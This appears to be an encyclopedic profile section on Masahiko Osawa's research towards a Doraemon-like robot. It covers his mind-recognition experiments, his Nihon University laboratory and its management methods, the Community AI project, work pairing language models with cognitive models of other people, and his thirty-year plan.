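Iida and Osawa made a first attempt to measure recognition. Thirteen people aged 21 to 24 read 12 short exchanges between a person and an AI, and rated the AI from 1 (a mere machine without a mind) to 7 (close to a human with a mind). In one situation, the person plans to drink beer with dinner. In one version, the AI advises against it because there is a health check the next day. In another, it does so because it wants the person to stay healthy and they have been drinking too much lately. Iida and Osawa call the first a design reply, since it follows from a rule or circumstance, and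 the second an intentional reply, since it comes from a wish and a belief. They varied the person's lines in the same way.

Intentional replies scored higher than design replies in all three situations. The researchers had also expected people to sense more of a mind when the AI seemed to think as the person did, so that an intentional reply would score highest after an intentional remark. But the kind of remark made no clear difference, and in a situation about weekend work the result was the opposite of what they had predicted. Even the preference for intentional replies is hard to interpret, because those replies were longer and some of them were kinder. Some readers commented that the reasoning from wishes and beliefs was mechanical.

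The researchers said that the experiment needed a major overhaul and that the question "does it have a mind?" may be too vague. This could be a serious problem for any project that relies on social recognition, because if 13 readers mean different things by "a mind", their agreement would not show what they had recognised.

The small test is also awkward for Osawa because the readers changed their ratings in response to a few words on a page. A company that wanted people to credit its robot with a mind could write such lines without giving the robot any wishes.

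*AI and World Models* objects to this kind of design on principle. People instinctively infer mental states in anything that can converse with them, and the paper regards this as a misconception when the thing is a language model. It warns that "any human interaction based on a falsehood has intrinsic risk" and that a system that encourages the misconception adds to the danger. The paper is about language models, but the objection applies at least as well to a robot designed to make people sense a mind. A lonely owner might confide in such a robot, or take its advice, because he believes it cares what happens to him.

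Osawa gives two replies of his own. The first, from the paper with Iida, is that the AI must be one of the judges. If only people's opinions counted, any machine that behaved as if it had a mind would pass, however it worked inside. If the AI's own belief also counts, engineers have to build something that can reach that belief in a sound way. This rules out mere imitation, but it does little to help the lonely owner. He would meet robots from the first step long before anyone completed the third, and a robot that sincerely overrated itself could mislead him just as badly as one that only imitated a mind.

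His second reply, from the 2023 interview, is that people never see each other's minds either and rely on assumptions. This is true, but each person knows their own mind and has good reason to think other people are built the same way. They have no such reason to think this about a robot. In the same interview, Osawa called his account provisional and said he hoped to find a better one.

Osawa could give a better reply, though he does not give it in the interview or in the paper with Iida. Recognition does not have to depend on a falsehood. Children can see that Okada's bin has no hand, for example, and they help it anyway. Osawa could require that people still recognise a robot's mind after they have known it for a long time and learned how it works. His relaxed rule already allows for the long acquaintance, so he would only have to add that people must know how the robot works.

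Robots that show their limits also avoid raising excessive expectations. In *社会的受容性を志向するロブジェクト概念の提案とその教育分野への応用*, a doctoral thesis from Okada's university, 本所 (2026) observes that social robots modelled on people or animals tend to raise such expectations, and proposes giving everyday objects such as lamps and microphones a little autonomy instead. Minidora is a compromise, a character with obvious limits, but people would expect a great deal of a finished Doraemon, which would talk, give advice and look after a child. Osawa could test the stricter rule now by explaining to half of a robot's users exactly how it works and asking all of them, some months later, whether it has a mind.

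## Nihon University, his research centre and current work, 2020–2026

Osawa joined Nihon University's Department of Information Science as an assistant professor in April 2020, days after finishing at Keio. That December he became director of RINGS, a new research centre in the university's College of Humanities and Sciences, and in April 2023 he became an associate professor. He still held both posts in the winter of 2026, according to 塾.

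Osawa was running a research centre, RINGS, eight months into his first academic post, which is early. He told アド・スタディーズ that the centre grew out of his teaching. In his first year, he said, he worked closely with every student in his laboratory, each did well at something they had chosen, and colleagues in the faculty noticed. Given the dates, the faculty acted on less than a year of results.

More students came in the second year, and Osawa could no longer give each of them as much attention. He focused on designing procedures for running the group, but students who did not fit them began to look like failures. He had become a university teacher to change the belief that marks determine a person's worth, and he did not want to repeat it in his own laboratory. By 2023 he was leaving much of the routine work to colleagues and trying to look after whatever it missed.

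### Teams, researchers and students

Until 2022 the laboratory had three teams. The interaction team built robots that make people sense a mind in them, the first of Osawa's three steps towards a robot with a mind. The intelligence team worked on the second step, programs that read people's minds. The implementation team helped to run the organisation so that the research would reach as many users as possible. No team was assigned the third step, getting a robot to sense its own mind, which is reasonable because the robot would first need a working program from the intelligence team.

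In 2023 three people with track records in research or business joined Osawa, and each led a team. Students joined the teams, and Osawa supported them all. He said he now wanted to put more energy into combining the separate work of the interaction and intelligence teams. Seniority does not decide who leads a project. At one public event, students were to teach with Osawa as their assistant.

Kohei Okuoka, who had studied telepresence robots with Osawa at Keio, was probably one of the three. He gives April 2023 as the start of his present post as a researcher in Osawa's laboratory. He had worked at Nihon University as a project researcher from September 2020 to February 2022, while he was a doctoral student at Keio. He received his doctorate in January 2024 and has been a visiting researcher at Keio since that April. Another of Osawa's collaborators at Nihon University is Ayu Iida, who wrote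 the formal account of social recognition with him.

Students set the criteria for their own assessment. Osawa adapted objectives and key results (OKR), a method companies use in which people state an aim and choose measurable results that would show they reached it. Every quarter the students present how they did, and Osawa comments at length, usually to tell them they aimed too low or left out their best work.

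New members begin with long training in how to introduce themselves. Osawa marks most student work partly on effort, because students are not professionals, but he judges self-introductions only on whether they hold the audience's attention and move them. He reasons that nobody else can be the expert on that subject. He says the training makes his students strong in job interviews, though he gave no figures.

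The title of his second book, *Jibun no Hanashi wo Shiyou* (Let's Talk About Ourselves), fits this training closely. PHP Institute published it, as well as his first book. It probably came out after the 2023 interview, because the profile printed there lists only the Doraemon book, while the one Keio University printed in 2026 lists both.

RINGS takes students from every field in the college, which teaches humanities as well as sciences. One student with low vision likes listening to music through earphones when he goes out, but in unfamiliar places he had to give up the music and concentrate on spoken directions. He built a white cane that guides its user by vibration alone, and it won second prize in a national student competition on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. He told Osawa that his visual impairment was a strength, and later went to work for a camera maker he loved. The cane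 has little to do with Doraemon, but it is a good example of what Osawa wants from the centre because the student chose the problem and knew more about it than his teachers did.

### The sea urchin and the Community AI project

Osawa also made this way of running a laboratory a subject of his research, and calls it the sea-urchin organisation (ウニ型組織). In his fiscal 2022 report to the university, he contrasted it with the usual kind of organisation, which sets rules, roles and channels of communication to reach a goal. In a sea-urchin organisation, members help one another with their individual goals, and the organisation is supposed to grow as they do. The name presumably refers to spines that point in every direction. His team observed the idea in practice in the laboratory and in RINGS, and ran workshops on it for high schools.

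Both places are poor test sites on their own. Students choose to join and leave after a few years, and nobody loses money if their aims diverge. A company with a product to deliver would find out much sooner whether its employees' goals combine to produce anything.

Companies are where Osawa took the idea next. He combined it with HAI in the Community AI project, which has three parts. They were at different stages when he described them in the fiscal 2022 report:

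| Part | What it is meant to do | Stage in fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring AI | Support one-to-one talks between a manager and a subordinate | Joint research with a company; the team had built a system, evaluated it at RINGS and begun automating it with the data |
| Matching AI | Suggest which members of an organisation should meet, based on their OKR goals | Early checks; joint research with a company planned for the next year |
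| Management AI | Help people manage their tasks and motivation, using activity records from the note-taking program Notion | Development just starting |

The project follows from Osawa's experience in his second year at the university. He had been mentoring students in person, introducing people to one another and noticing when somebody had lost heart, until there were too many students for him to do this for each one.

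It also carries a risk that is smaller in his laboratory. A student's quarterly goals matter mostly to the student, but an employer could use a record of what employees tell their mentor, or of how motivated they are, in ways that hurt them. Employees who suspected this would stop being candid, and the mentoring would be worth little. The sea-urchin principle would hold in a company only if employees controlled the record.

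Osawa's longest publicly documented company partnership from these years is with artience, a Japanese chemicals group. In 2024 they announced joint research on a future in which people live alongside AI agents, and artience showed a product of this research, an HAI experience called Tomonigo, at that year's CEATEC technology fair. artience was also a gold sponsor of HAI 2025, the field's international conference, held on Keio's Hiyoshi campus from 10 to 13 November 2025. It had a booth there and gave a talk about using HAI in society.

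Masahiko Osawa does not appear to have organised the conference, although the Keio University interview includes a photograph from it. The general chair was an associate professor at Keio, according to the speaker's note for his talk *How to Design Benchmarks for Augmented Society*. In *HAI2025に参加しました*, 上町 thanked a Professor Osawa of Keio University for hosting. Both descriptions fit Hirotaka Osawa.

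### Modelling the other person

Osawa's most direct work towards Doraemon in these years concerns the other-model, which he needs for the second of his three steps. His first grant at Nihon University, 2.2 million yen for 2020 and 2021, paid for a version meant to adapt to an individual's personality quickly and accurately. He described the results in his final report, *エージェントが個人の性格へ高速かつ高精度に適応できる3段階他者モデルの構築* (2022).

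The design has three levels and uses models of typical people, so an agent that meets a stranger can start from a familiar type. This should take far less data than learning the person from nothing. The design is weak when someone resembles none of the types, so Osawa treated novelty detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in the training data, as the foundation of the system. His team found an advantage in doing this in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which room grows very fast with distance from the centre, which suits categories that branch into ever finer subcategories. The work won an IEEE award for undergraduates.

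The team tested the models of typical people with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide separately each round whether to cooperate or betray. A player always scores more in a round by betraying, but both score more if both cooperate than if both betray. Over many rounds, it helps to know the other player's character, because a forgiving opponent and a vengeful one call for different play. The researchers looked at whether their agent could adapt its behaviour to its opponent's personality.

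The game is a clean test because each move is one of two choices and the payoffs are fixed. This also makes it much easier than living with a child such as Nobita, who may not know what he wants and often says something else. Osawa had changed his mind about language by the time of his next work on the other-model, which addressed the harder problem of what people mean but do not say.

### From avoiding language to using it

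Osawa had deliberately kept natural language out of his early research. In the Japanese text of his 2026 interview, he explained that a Doraemon that used words superficially would make the essence of intelligence harder to see. This worry is sensible because he judges a robot by how people respond to it, and a robot that talks well will impress people whether or not it understands them. Minidora cannot talk, so it cannot impress people in this way.

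Osawa changed his view when he saw large language models. He told 塾 he felt they had captured the essence of intelligence, and he began to use them. He now aims for a Doraemon that connects with people through both heart (*kokoro*) and language (*kotoba*). He expects to adopt other useful technologies in the same way if they appear in the next ten or twenty years.

Osawa still finds two things missing, and the first is the heart. He says that conventional deep learning, the basis of ChatGPT and similar systems, has difficulty producing a caring heart that everybody would recognise as Doraemon's, and that HAI has to supply it. Since he defines a heart by whether people recognise one, this is a claim about how people will react to a machine. Researchers could test it by letting people live with a robot that runs on a language model alone and another that adds his methods.

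The second gap is easier to study. In his fiscal 2024 report, Osawa wrote that language models had been poor at sensing unspoken meaning. A host who mentions the time of the last train, for example, may be hoping that the guests will leave, and a reply about the timetable would miss the point. His group tried to correct this by joining a language model to an other-model in two ways:

- In LEC (LLM embedded in cognitive model), an ordinary program lays down the steps for working out what the other person has in mind, and a language model carries out each step.
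- In CEL (cognitive model embedded in LLM), there is no separate program. The language model gets the whole procedure and has to follow it by itself.

LEC improved performance, but Osawa reported no such gain for CEL. One likely reason is that a language model following a long instruction can skip steps that a program would have to run.

The first experiment used ChatGPT's ordinary web page, with one model and one group of settings, which was too little to support a claim about language models in general. The group then ran a larger test on three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, and varied how random the output was, how many of the likely next words the model considered, and how long the answer could be. In the situations they tested, the more capable models were no better at inferring what the speaker intended. Adding the cognitive model helped across models and settings.

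This supports part of Osawa's old worry, because the newer models write far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but the improvement did not carry over to understanding the speaker. Language models might still learn to do this. The researchers chose situations that require reading between the lines, and a later model might handle them without help. The separate other-model would then lose much of its engineering value, though it could still be useful as an account of how people understand each other.

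The government's research funding programme awarded Osawa an early-career grant, starting in fiscal 2025, to continue this work. A company is working with him on practical uses, and another project at the college is extending the method from Japanese to other languages.

The laboratory still studies robots that use little language. In October 2024 Kimura, Fukuda, Omori and Osawa presented a paper at the Japanese Cognitive Science Society's conference on what happens when a robot stops. They noted that a motionless robot can make a bad impression, and considered a design in which the agent's soul appears to leave the robot's body before the body stops. The problem arises partly because Osawa has succeeded in getting people to sense a mind in robots. An owner who senses one may feel that something has died when the robot stops, as they would not with a washing machine. The departing soul would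 spare the owner that feeling by adding another fiction about what is inside the robot.

### The plan to 2044

In 2023 Osawa said that the first quarter of his thirty-year plan, which began in 2014, was over. He said the results of the first decade included a doctorate on AGI, a research centre, WBA Future Leaders, a definition of Doraemon and a prototype robot. He felt he had outlined how to build Doraemon.

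By 2029, the halfway point of the plan, he wants the Community AI project to have produced results and his surroundings to be arranged so that he can concentrate on Doraemon. For several years of the plan, a good part of his effort therefore goes into tools for organisations. This could help if the tools take over some of the work of looking after a large group and bring in companies willing to fund the rest. But the tools could also become a career of their own.

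In 2026 he told Keio University that the project had moved faster than he expected over its first ten years. He mentioned the definition, the fields and technologies he had identified as necessary, and the support of collaborators, institutions and companies. Apart from the arrival of generative AI, which others built, these are mostly preparations. They make the work more likely to continue but do not indicate how close he is to building the robot. He did not give the original schedule in the interview, so readers cannot check how far ahead of it he is.

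Osawa uses two similar Japanese words to describe his goal for 2044. He promises *kanryō* (完了), the completion of a piece of work, but not *kansei* (完成), the perfecting of a thing, because people imagine Doraemon differently. He says he will still do everything he can to reach *kansei*.

That is a real retreat from defining Doraemon by social recognition. Under the strict version of the rule, the project could finish on time without having built Doraemon. The promise is more honest, since no laboratory can set a date by which the whole world will agree, but it leaves open what would count as failure. The deadline would mean more if he set a minimum target, such as a certain number of households that had lived with the robot for a year and called it Doraemon.

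Osawa also wants the experts who contribute and the members of the public who support them to find happiness in building Doraemon. This aim does not depend on what they have built by 2044. Alongside his research, he runs a children's group for building Doraemon, returning to the volunteer work with children that he did as an undergraduate.

### Public statements on AI and society

In 2022, *Forbes Japan* named Osawa to its 30 Under 30 list of Japanese people it thought would change the world. In June that year he spoke at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's conference in Kyoto on rethinking what people mean by "artificial intelligence" in the current boom. Companies and local governments have taken an interest in his work on organisations, and he reported that it had led to public lectures.

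Osawa's comments on AI's effect on society are mostly about who gets to use it. For people who are uncomfortable with technology, he proposes a machine that they like enough to learn from, as in his example of the grandparent and the smartphone.

This is a good answer for people who are put off by manuals and menus. Others are wary because they know systems make mistakes or because they don't want a company to have their data. A likeable robot might win them over without addressing either objection, and they would be worse off for having trusted it. Osawa's approach would serve them better if the robot were as good at telling users what it cannot do and where their data goes as it is at making friends.

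The sources consulted contain no statement by Osawa on AGI risk or governance.
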